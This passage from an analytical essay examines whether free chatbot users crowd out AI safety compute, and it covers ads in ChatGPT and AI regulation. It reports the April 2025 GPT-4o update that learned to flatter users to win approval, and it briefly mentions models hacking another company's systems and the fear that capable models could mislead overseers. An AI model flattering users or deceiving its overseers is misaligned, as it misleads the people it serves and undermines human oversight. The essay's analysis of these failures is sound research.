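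This is the most direct evidence that a leading lab gave safety researchers less than it had promised, but it doesn't show that free users were the cause. Gan cites an Epoch AI estimate that about three quarters of OpenAI's computing spending in 2024 went to research and development. So the safety team was competing for chips mostly with other researchers, although some of those researchers were presumably working on the next version of ChatGPT.

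Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the pledged amount would also have become a smaller share of its computing power over time, because it covered only 20% of what the company had secured by 2023. OpenAI's spending on computing has been growing about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, 20% of one year's computing is less than 7% of the next year's and about 2% of the year after that.

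In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called in *Science* for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A third of OpenAI's 2025 research spending was $6.4 billion. All the money OpenAI spent on free users that year would have covered less than two thirds of that sum.

The best recent figure is Anthropic's estimate of 17 September 2026 that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing between 13 and 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Research was only part of Anthropic's computing, so safety's share of the total must have been below 6%. If the week was typical, Anthropic spent less than about $540 million on computing for safety in the first half of 2026.

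Anthropic based its 6% estimate on best-effort labels of its work during one week, which may have been unusual. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company also said safety research often needs less computing power than training the most capable models, so the share doesn't directly measure its total safety effort. A researcher who spends a month reading a model's transcripts uses little computing power but is paid a full salary. A figure for safety staff would help, but the 6% covers only computing.

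It is also the only measured safety share that Gan cites for any lab. Neither OpenAI's accounts, as Zitron reports them, nor Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 costs has a line for safety, so these figures can't show whether OpenAI's safety budget rose or fell as its free audience grew.

One outsider, Finke, has tried to fill the gap by counting publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and uses a language model to identify the safety work from the titles. The share of safety work rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic.

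The decline at Anthropic may not be real. A commenter noted that many of the company's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not included. Another objected that labs rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, so the share of publications is a poor measure of the share of effort. Finke acknowledged that the link between the two was doubtful. OpenAI's rising share is weak evidence that its large free audience has not taken resources away from safety work.

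### Gan's model of who should pay for safety

Gan asks whether a lab that has to spend more computing power on safety should take it from customers or from capability research. He keeps the 18-month takeoff period and the 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed from his model of the race, but models only one lab. A regulator wants to reduce the risk as far as possible while limiting what customers lose, and cannot delay any stage of progress by more than 12 months.

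Gan assumed that at full speed the lab puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Safety therefore gets about 9% of the computing power used for research, which is more than Anthropic's 6%.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, and the danger at any moment is multiplied by exp(−*S*). Each month adds

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%))

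to the stock, where *s* is the share of computing power that goes to safety. Half of the learning happens without any dedicated computing, for example because the lab studies the models it has already released. The other half has diminishing returns. If *s* rises from 5% to 14.8%, learning speeds up by only 36%.

Customers also face diminishing returns, because the value of the service they get rises with the square root of their share. Cutting that share from 45% to 35.2% costs them

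1 − √(35.2 / 45) = 11.5%

of the service they would have had during the 18 months. Gan uses this as his main limit on what customers can lose. It pays for a safety share of 14.8%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

Better timing lowers the risk to 51% for the same loss to customers. The lab starts with more than a third of its computing power on safety and lowers the share in steps, returning to 5% halfway through the rise in capability. Knowledge gained early protects every later stage, and customers lose less early on because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models then. In a version where the full-speed risk is 25%, the same approach cuts it to 14%.

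Taking the chips from capability research also delays the end of the period by about three days per percentage point moved, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up. A point taken from research therefore cuts the total danger by 25% more than a point taken from customers. But the delay makes customers wait longer for better models, and for the chips that the lab will no longer need for capability research once the period ends.

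The better source of computing power for extra safety work therefore depends on how much of the lab's computing power could serve customers afterwards. Gan puts the threshold at 63.5%. If customers could use more than that, the extra computing power should come from their share, and if they could use less, at least some should come from capability research. If all the freed chips could serve customers, their share would rise to 95%. If the freed chips were unsuitable, as chips built for training might be, customers would stay at 45%. The best fixed split would then leave that share unchanged, cut capability research to 40.7% and raise safety to 14.3%, for a risk of 55%.

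The 63.5% threshold is sensitive to Gan's assumptions. If the lab started with 65% of its computing power in capability research, the threshold would be 97%, and all the computing power customers could use should come from that research. If customers' returns diminished more slowly than the square root implies, the threshold could fall to 43%. Gan also assumes that safety work doesn't make models more capable. When it does, following a rule chosen in advance can leave risk several percentage points above the lowest achievable level.

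Gan applies the result to Anthropic. At least 73% of its computing spending in early 2026 went to something other than paying customers, so he concludes that the chips should come from capability research. This conclusion requires capability research to have taken more than about 64% of the spending. The 73% also includes free users, internal use and safety work, and if these together took more than nine percentage points, the research share could be too low. Gan acknowledges that he can't rule this out.

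### Where the chips from free users would go

Gan counts all customers equally, whether or not they pay. A lab would not, since it loses little income by cutting off free users. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about equally between inference and research, and free users took 40 to 50% of the inference, or 20 to 25% of the total. Gan's tripling of safety research needs only about ten percentage points of that total.

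What matters is whether the lab would actually use the chips that way. Suppose that free users take 20 of the 45 points in Gan's scenario and that the lab cuts them off. Entering the new shares in his equations gives these results:

| What the lab does | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its free users | 50% | 5% | 45% | 18 months | 75% |
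| Cuts them off and splits the chips as Anthropic splits its research computing | 68.8% | 6.2% | 25% | 16 months | 76% |
| Cuts them off and gives all the chips to safety | 50% | 25% | 25% | 18 months | 46% |

The middle row assumes that the lab gives 6% of the freed chips to safety and 94% to capability research. Safety researchers get almost a quarter more computing power, but the lab also advances faster, and the two effects nearly cancel. In this scenario, free users hardly change the risk unless a rule or a promise reserves their chips for safety. This row applies Gan's equations to a policy that he rules out, because in his baseline scenario no policy may raise capability research above its starting share of 50%.

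If free use displaced safety and capability research in proportion to Anthropic's split between them, it would take nearly 16 chips from capability research for every chip it took from safety research. Critics who say that free use takes resources from safety research therefore have to explain why it doesn't take more from capability research.

A second model gives a similar estimate of how much capability research would gain. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress in AI software is proportional to

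*labour*^0.55 × *research computing*^0.45

If OpenAI had moved the chips serving its free users to research in 2025, its research computing would have grown by 40 to 50% and, by this formula, its progress would have been 16 to 20% faster. Gan's version, which uses an exponent of 0.5 instead of 0.45, gives 18 to 22%. Considering chips alone, people who want AI development to slow down might therefore welcome a large free tier.

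Critics reply that the 94 to 6 split is an average, and a lab that runs short of chips may not cut everything in proportion. Capability research leads to the next product, while much of the benefit of work on catastrophic risk goes to outsiders, so a manager under pressure might cut safety work first. OpenAI's treatment of its alignment team in 2023 and 2024 fits this. If serving free users reduced safety's share by two percentage points to 3% in Gan's scenario, learning would slow by 11% and the risk would rise from 75% to about 80%. The change is modest for a 40% cut because half of the learning in the model needs no dedicated chips.

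### Money is not fixed, but chips are for a while

Labs don't have a fixed budget in the usual sense, because investors cover their losses. This weakens the claim that free users displace safety work, which assumes a fixed budget. Tolomia reports that OpenAI ended 2025 with just over $50 billion in assets, almost half of it in cash, and closed a $122 billion funding round in 2026. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand at Anthropic in October. By the estimate above, Anthropic's spending on computing for safety in the first half of the year was less than half a percent of that.

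Anthropic has promised far more than $131 billion to its computing suppliers over the coming years, so the money isn't idle. But a lab that can raise sums like these can afford the few hundred million dollars that would double its safety computing. If it doesn't spend the money, the more likely reasons are that its managers think the present amount is enough, that they can't find enough good researchers, or that they would rather use the chips for something else.

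Labs have more trouble getting chips than money. Anthropic buys most of its computing power under multi-year commitments made well before it uses the hardware, so free users and researchers share a supply that was largely set in advance. A lab can still buy some extra computing power. Anthropic took on $5 billion of higher-cost short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, which Sacra reports as the main reason its margin fell.

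The leading labs also have room to expand. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that all the top labs together probably used less than half. For now, they can therefore grow faster than the world's supply by taking a larger share of it. Within a few years they may hold so much of the total that they can grow only as fast as factories make new chips. Serving free users would then compete with research for computing power much more directly than it does today.

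Losing customers would create the opposite problem, leaving a lab with spare chips and less cash to pay for them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's commitments are fixed while its customers can leave at any time. If many left, safety researchers might have plenty of computing power but face job cuts. Their work tends to need fewer chips than training large models does, so cuts to the salary budget could hurt them more than cuts to computing.

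Free users might also bring in the money that pays for both kinds of research. Some of them subscribe, and advertising to the rest could cover part of their cost. A large audience also impresses investors. But Anthropic's spending on computing has been rising fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI, even though Anthropic has few consumers. More money doesn't guarantee more safety work. OpenAI's research spending more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, and its accounts don't show how much of the increase went to safety.

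Better disclosure could settle much of this. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing by type of work and publish the totals. In their invented example, a lab under no restraint uses 66% of its computing power for capability research, while a lab that has agreed to slow down uses 20% for that research and 51% to serve customers. They estimate that thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That error would be small compared with the share for capability research, but if they mean six percentage points, it would be as large as Anthropic's whole safety share.

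Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan for outside evaluators to monitor Anthropic's figures from within the company. To test whether free use takes computing power from safety work, they would need monthly figures that list free and paid inference separately. OpenAI's decision to lift the limit on free text messages in August 2026 would have made a good test. If safety's share of OpenAI's computing power fell that autumn while the share for capability research held steady, free use was probably taking chips from safety work. If both shares fell, or neither did, the critics' case would be much weaker.

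## How a free mass audience changes the safety of the product

Free users affect the assistant itself as well as the lab's supply of chips. A lab that gives its assistant away needs people to come back, so it has a reason to make the assistant enjoyable, even if that means telling them what they want to hear. A very large audience also includes many people who could come to harm, and pressure from families, reporters and lawyers gives the lab a reason to protect them. Both pressures affect product safety, but it is much less clear whether either affects work on catastrophic risk.

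### How free use pays

A lab can recover the cost of a free user by showing her ads or persuading her to subscribe. Either way, the lab benefits when she returns often, because someone who opens ChatGPT every day sees more ads than someone who opens it once a month and is more likely to reach the usage limits that make a paid plan attractive.

Long conversations are less clearly profitable than long sessions on a social network, because every reply uses computing power. If a message brings in *a* in advertising on average and costs *k* to answer, a user who sends *n* messages a month earns the lab

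*n* × (*a* − *k*)

When an extra message brings in less revenue than it costs to serve (*a* < *k*), the lab gains from a longer conversation only if it makes the user more likely to subscribe or return.

Labs also train their models partly on users' approval, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. People tend to approve of being agreed with, so this training can lead to sycophancy, where a model flatters users or agrees with them too readily.

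### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI published its rules for ads on 16 January 2026, about three weeks before the first ads appeared. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would never sell users' data to advertisers. It also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Two days earlier, Google had said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, according to *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026).

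OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February, for logged-in adults on the free tier and ChatGPT Go. Labelled ads appear below the answer. OpenAI chooses them by the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to ads. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), advertisers bid in an auction that favours relevant ads, and the price depends on the next-best bid. OpenAI shows no ads to people who say they are under 18 or whom it predicts to be, and none in conversations about health, mental health or politics.

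Advertising income grew about thirtyfold in nine months. The figures below are annualised, meaning they scale up a recent period to a full year. Dividing them by the approximate number of free ChatGPT users shows how little each one brings in.

| 2026 | Annualised advertising income | Per non-paying user per month |
|---|---|---|
| March | $100 million | About 1 cent |
| Late August | $1 billion | About 9 cents |
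| Before the November holidays | $2 billion | About 15 cents |
| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | $3 billion | About 23 cents |

The March figure comes from EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate*. The last two come from Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, as reported in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion rate may not last, because Cyber Monday is one of the busiest shopping days of the year. OpenAI projected about $35 billion in total revenue for 2026, so ads are still a small part of its business. But by October it was showing them in 83 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

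A free user cost OpenAI roughly 55 cents a month in 2025, so even the December rate would cover only about two fifths of that. On these numbers *a* is below *k*, and advertising alone gives OpenAI no reason to prolong the average conversation. It does have a reason to want people to return when they are about to buy something, especially as most campaigns are now billed by the click or optimised for a result such as a sale. If the cost of a free user fell by 60%, or ad prices rose enough, long conversations would start to cover their own cost.

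### What the promises rule out

The promise about answers forbids the crudest abuse, an advertiser paying to change what ChatGPT recommends, but outsiders would struggle to catch a subtler one. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users can't check whether training has nudged answers towards a product. It also expresses doubt that a model can reliably recognise sensitive topics among billions of personal questions.

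The promise about time spent is looser, since a company can keep it and still pursue daily visits. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI in February 2026, warned in an essay carried by DT Next that OpenAI reportedly already optimises for daily active users, probably by making the model more flattering. She was relying on reports, so this is weak evidence of what the company does. She also accepted that advertising can keep the best tools from being limited to people who can pay.

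OpenAI said in March that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust, and in August that those measures remained strong, but it gave no figures. It also plans to let businesses interact with users in "more native ways", which could make ads harder to tell apart from the conversation.

### The flattering update of April 2025

ChatGPT became noticeably more sycophantic ten months before it carried any ads. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

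OpenAI said it trains model updates by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that score each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In some cases, the model's memory of a user also made the flattery worse.

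Adding users' approval as a training signal can produce a flattering model even if nobody wants one, as an invented example shows. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If it counts for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering answer wins whenever approval counts for more than a third of the total.

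Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the launch that the model felt "slightly off", though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The model did well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI went with these results over its testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

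The trial was very unlikely to catch the problem because OpenAI judged models in such trials by thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people used them. A model trained to win approval will do well on these measures.

On Sunday 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unhealthy personality, block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even small updates.

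OpenAI's account doesn't mention competitors, revenue or growth, so the episode can't show that the pursuit of users caused the flattery. It does show that seeking users' approval is enough to produce flattery, even without advertising. The mistake was much larger because about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that a single default personality could not suit them all.

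### Why flattery might keep users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often assistants flatter people and how this affects them. They tested 11 models on 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts. On the advice requests, people endorsed the writer's actions 39% of the time, and the models endorsed them far more often. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful or dishonest acts.

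Cheng and colleagues' headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, appears to be the average of three gaps in percentage points rather than a relative increase. The rates for advice requests and harmful acts also leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected what the user did. For a typical model, only about 1,400 of the 6,560 replies on harmful acts counted. Cheng and colleagues report finding the same pattern with other ways of counting.

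They then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds. Talking to the flattering assistant made them rate themselves 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

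People also preferred the flattering assistant. In the live conversations, they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted its competence 8% more and its morals 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. In one of the imagined disputes, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but the flattery swayed both groups equally.

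The 13% figure is the best evidence that flattery benefits a lab, but it probably overstates the benefit. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they instructed one assistant to treat the user's actions as reasonable and the other to treat them as unreasonable. A lab would instead be choosing between a flattering assistant and a balanced one, and people may like the balanced one nearly as much. The researchers also asked people what they would do after only a single session, and did not give them the chance to come back.

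Even a small effect on real behaviour would be worth a lot. In the earlier example of a paying user in India, a 95% chance of staying each month gave a lifetime value of ₹3,361. If flattery raised that chance to 96%, the value would rise to about ₹4,030, a gain of 20%.

### What heavy use goes with

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups.

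People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, saw other people less and depended on the chatbot more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But the researchers did not assign how much time people spent, so lonely people may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged almost 28 minutes. Most participants showed little emotional dependence, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

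The randomised part of the trial is more informative about design. People with the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day and text users for 4.4, so a more engaging assistant can raise use by around 40%. But for the same amount of time, the voice users were less dependent on the chatbot than the text users. A feature that keeps people talking need not harm them, so time spent is a poor measure of harm as well as a poor goal.

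### What scrutiny has added

Rare harms become frequent when an assistant has a large audience. If a problem harms one user in a million each week, it harms ten people a week at an assistant with 10 million users and 1,200 at ChatGPT, which has 1.2 billion. Some of their families will go to court or to a newspaper, so the public is more likely to learn about failures in a popular assistant.

OpenAI's recent safeguards have often followed this kind of attention. In June 2025 the New York Times described people whose conversations with ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions. The article prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which compared what OpenAI said about sycophancy with what it had done. In August the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. In September OpenAI introduced parental controls. Parents can link their account to their teenager's, set hours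 when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and receive a warning if ChatGPT detects signs of serious distress.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people each week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It said it had worked with over 170 mental health clinicians on its models' responses and, by its own measurements, had cut the share of unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%. OpenAI has since tried to predict which users are under 18, and it also uses these predictions to keep ads away from them.

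These measures came after the harm, and the US states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 still consider its chatbot dangerous for children. Scrutiny also works only if someone notices the harm. A family notices a suicide, but hardly anyone notices when a user doesn't apologise after being flattered. In one analysis by Cheng and colleagues, 75% of letters written after critical advice contained an apology or admission of fault, compared with 50% after flattery. Users who like flattery won't complain about it, so a mass audience puts much less pressure on labs to correct it.

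### Whether free users get the same protection

ChatGPT differs for free and paying users in at least two ways that could affect safety. The free tier runs on the smallest model in its line, and only free and Go users see ads. In its advertising principles, OpenAI promises free users answers independent of ads, but not the same model or safeguards that subscribers get.

A lab has good reasons to apply some protections to free and paying users alike. A filter that detects talk of suicide costs little compared with a lawsuit, and a court is unlikely to care whether the victim had a subscription. Trained behaviour is harder to make consistent across models, because each model is trained separately and a small one may misjudge situations that a larger one handles well. The small model might also flatter users less, since greater capability doesn't make a model more likely to disagree with them.

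A researcher could compare the free model with the paid ones fairly cheaply. One test could use Cheng and colleagues' 2,000 Reddit posts to measure whether the free model sides more often with people in the wrong. Another could use long conversations in which a simulated user gradually becomes distressed, since a single question may not reveal where a safeguard fails. Both tests would have to run in the app itself, because developers can access the same models without some of the app's protections.

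### Whether visible harms crowd out the rest

Work on visible harms could help with catastrophic risk because both may benefit from tests that detect flattery and from a habit of distrusting good scores. The April 2025 update is a small example of a model learning to score well instead of giving the good answers its makers wanted. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI fear that a more capable model would mislead its overseers in the same way.

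OpenAI's account also suggests that its process for assessing severe risks can improve the safety of the everyday product. In 2025 the company already checked potentially leading models for the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons before releasing them, but it described its review of everyday behaviour as "less robust and formalized". After the update, OpenAI allowed problems with personality or honesty to block a launch, as only other safety risks could before. In this case, at least, OpenAI applied part of its more established process to product safety, and the product work doesn't seem to have replaced that process.

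Testing for harms to users is more likely to crowd out testing for catastrophic risk when both need the same people in the same weeks. OpenAI fitted its tests for catastrophic risk into one week before launching GPT-4o in 2024. If a company adds tests for flattery, self-harm and teenagers' safety without moving the launch date, each test gets less time. A manager who has to drop a test will find it easier to drop one whose failure customers wouldn't see.

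Public attention also favours the visible harm. In February 2026 Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in the same week that the head of a safeguards team left Anthropic. Gizmodo described her warning about ads as "something real and imminent" and his warning as about "some vague, unnamed crisis". This is only one article, but a company that set its priorities by such coverage would assign its next hire to concerns about ads.

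OpenAI's training pauses of 2026 count against a simple version of this worry. The company stopped work on its most capable models because of their hacking while it was also facing lawsuits over harm to users. But the hacking was also visible, because the models had broken into another company's systems. The pauses are consistent with a lab that responds to whatever has already gone wrong in public. Such a lab would be badly prepared for a disaster that gives no warning.

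Labs could provide better evidence by reporting their work on protecting users separately from their work on preventing catastrophes. Anthropic's estimate that safety takes 6% of its research computing, for instance, doesn't separate the two. For each release, a lab could also publish how many days it spent on each kind of test and which kind, if any, delayed the launch. If OpenAI's tests for catastrophic risk had become shorter after the lawsuit of August 2025 while its tests for self-harm became longer, that would suggest that protecting users was crowding out work on catastrophic risk. The same change at Anthropic, which has far fewer consumers, would suggest another cause.

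## Whether regulators can use a lab's user base as leverage

Families and reporters have pushed OpenAI to protect some of its users, but governments have stronger tools. They can fine a company, audit it or block its product. People disagree about whether these tools work better when a company has many users. Some argue that scale gives governments leverage, because a service with 100 million European users is easy to define in a law, would be expensive to withdraw and has income to lose. Others argue that scale makes a service too popular to restrict, because the company knows that the people who would lose access are voters.

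Suppose, for illustration, that blocking an assistant for a month costs each user €5 in lost convenience. If the block also spares each user €6 of harm, it is worthwhile whether the assistant has one million users or 159 million. The size of a catastrophe, though, doesn't depend on how many people use the assistant. If the block cuts the chance of a €1 trillion disaster by one in 10,000, it is worth €100 million, which is far more than the €5 million it costs one million users but far less than the €795 million it costs 159 million. A threat to block a popular assistant is therefore least credible against risks that fall mostly on people who don't use it. Fines and audits largely avoid this problem because the service keeps running.

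### Laws that count users

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on the risks of online services, imposes its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot designated under the Act, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). OpenAI had reported 159 million monthly users for the six months to March 2026, up from about 41 million a year earlier. The threshold counts free users as well as paying ones, so offering an assistant for free brings a lab under the strictest duties sooner.

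OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet ChatGPT's new obligations under the EU's Digital Services Act. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the risks OpenAI must assess and reduce, including illegal content, harm to minors, damage to users' physical and mental well-being, and threats to elections and public security. OpenAI must also pay for independent audits, give approved researchers access to data and publish a record of its ads. Fines can reach 6% of global revenue, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). That would be about $2.1 billion on OpenAI's projected revenue for 2026.

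It is unsettled how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The 159 million figure counts people who used its search function, and many conversations involve no search. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argued before the designation that ChatGPT was a hybrid of a search engine and a platform. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would then have to include in its risk assessment. They also argue that the law lets the Commission examine how OpenAI designs and trains the underlying model, because these choices affect what users see.

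These duties are mostly about product safety. They cover some catastrophic misuse, since a model that helped someone make a weapon would threaten public security. A company must also assess its risks before adding a feature likely to affect them seriously, and a new model in ChatGPT could count as one. But the duties don't cover a model that escapes its overseers inside a lab before anyone outside has used it, because that model is not part of a search engine.

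The EU's AI Act comes closer to tying duties on catastrophic risk to the size of a lab's user base. It puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can also designate models that used less, based on criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, two of which concern users. One is the number of registered end users, for which the Act sets no threshold. The other is reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users have access to the model.

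The Commission could therefore designate the small model behind a popular free tier because of its audience, even if its training compute fell below the threshold. The developer would then have to test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission does not appear to have designated a model on these grounds. It would gain little while the labs with the largest audiences already owe these duties for other models trained far above the threshold.

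California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, however many users they have. Its fuller duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. Another California law, SB 942, does depend on user numbers. It requires labels on images, audio and video made by generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users.

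| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Models kept inside the lab | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess and reduce harms from the service, undergo audits, open data to researchers | Not covered | 6% of global revenue |
| EU AI Act (systemic risk) | 10^25 calculations, or a Commission decision that can consider user numbers | Test for dangerous capabilities, reduce risks, report incidents | Covered during development if the lab plans to release them; largely exempt if it doesn't | 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
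| California SB 53 | 10^26 calculations, plus $500 million in revenue for the fuller duties | Publish a catastrophic-risk plan, report incidents, summarise internal risks | Covered | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 942 | One million monthly users | Label AI-made media and offer a detection tool | Not covered | $5,000 per violation per day |

The law in the table that covers the most of a lab's internal work has a much lower maximum fine than the two EU laws. A $1 million fine is trivial for a company with $10 billion in quarterly revenue, although a public finding that it broke the law could do more damage through lawsuits and harm to its reputation. The user-based EU law has the largest fine, but its duties mostly apply only to the product.

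A user threshold also misses some labs. Anthropic builds some of the most capable models, but Claude has less than 1% of the chatbot market by one estimate. SB 53 covers Anthropic, while the Digital Services Act's strictest duties probably don't.

### What the Google judgment does to Gemini

Competition authorities act on user bases more directly, because they decide how companies may win users. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ordered remedies for Google's illegal monopoly in search and applied several of them to the Gemini app. According to the Department of Justice, Google can't require phone makers to carry Gemini in order to license another Google app. It can't make payments for placing one app depend on placing another, or on keeping Gemini on a device for more than a year. It also can't forbid partners from carrying rival assistants.

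Gemini played no part in the finding that Google broke the law. The Department of Justice's appeal brief, *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), explains that chatbots had barely entered the market at the time of the 2023 trial. By 2025 witnesses were describing them as a threat to Google's search business, so the judge wanted to stop Google from using the same contracts to control them. Google itself had proposed extending the contract bans to AI products, but it objects to sharing its search data with AI companies.

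Google can still pay to make Gemini the default, provided the deal isn't exclusive and lasts a year or less. The government wanted to ban nearly all payments for search, but Mehta refused because of what he called a "substantial risk of harm" to device makers, mobile carriers and browser developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). Without the payments, they might invest less, and phones might cost more. This resembles the claim that some services are too popular to restrict, except that here Google's business partners were the ones who had come to depend on it, and the harm they would suffer without the payments became a reason to let the payments continue.

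The Justice Department has appealed against that part of the ruling. It argues that a court must first order relief that restores competition, and may weigh hardship to others only when choosing between remedies that would work. It adds that Mehta offered only "hope" that Google would not outbid its rivals for placement. The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, makes the same case in *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026), citing a rise in Gemini's share of the consumer chatbot market from 7% in December 2024 to nearly 30%. Payments may not have caused that rise, since Google also improved its models and promoted Gemini through its own products. The group expects the appeal court to hear arguments in early 2027.

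One condition in the judgment resembles a safety rule. Google must share search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies, and a technical committee advises on the data security standards they must meet. The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but by May Google had not yet had to share any data, partly because the committee had not settled the privacy safeguards, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026). A court can thus make access to a valuable asset conditional on careful handling, and withhold it until the rules are ready.

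A court would find it much harder to require tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons in the same way. Data security rules protect people from risks that the remedy itself creates. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities would do nothing to restore competition in search, which the Justice Department considers the court's first duty.

### WhatsApp, Android and India

On 15 October 2025, Meta introduced terms that banned other companies' general-purpose assistants from the interface businesses use to connect to WhatsApp, leaving only Meta AI. In November, the Italian Competition Authority (2025) added these terms to an existing investigation into how Meta had built its assistant into WhatsApp. On 24 December, it ordered Meta to suspend the terms, finding that they could cause serious and irreparable harm to competition while the case continued.

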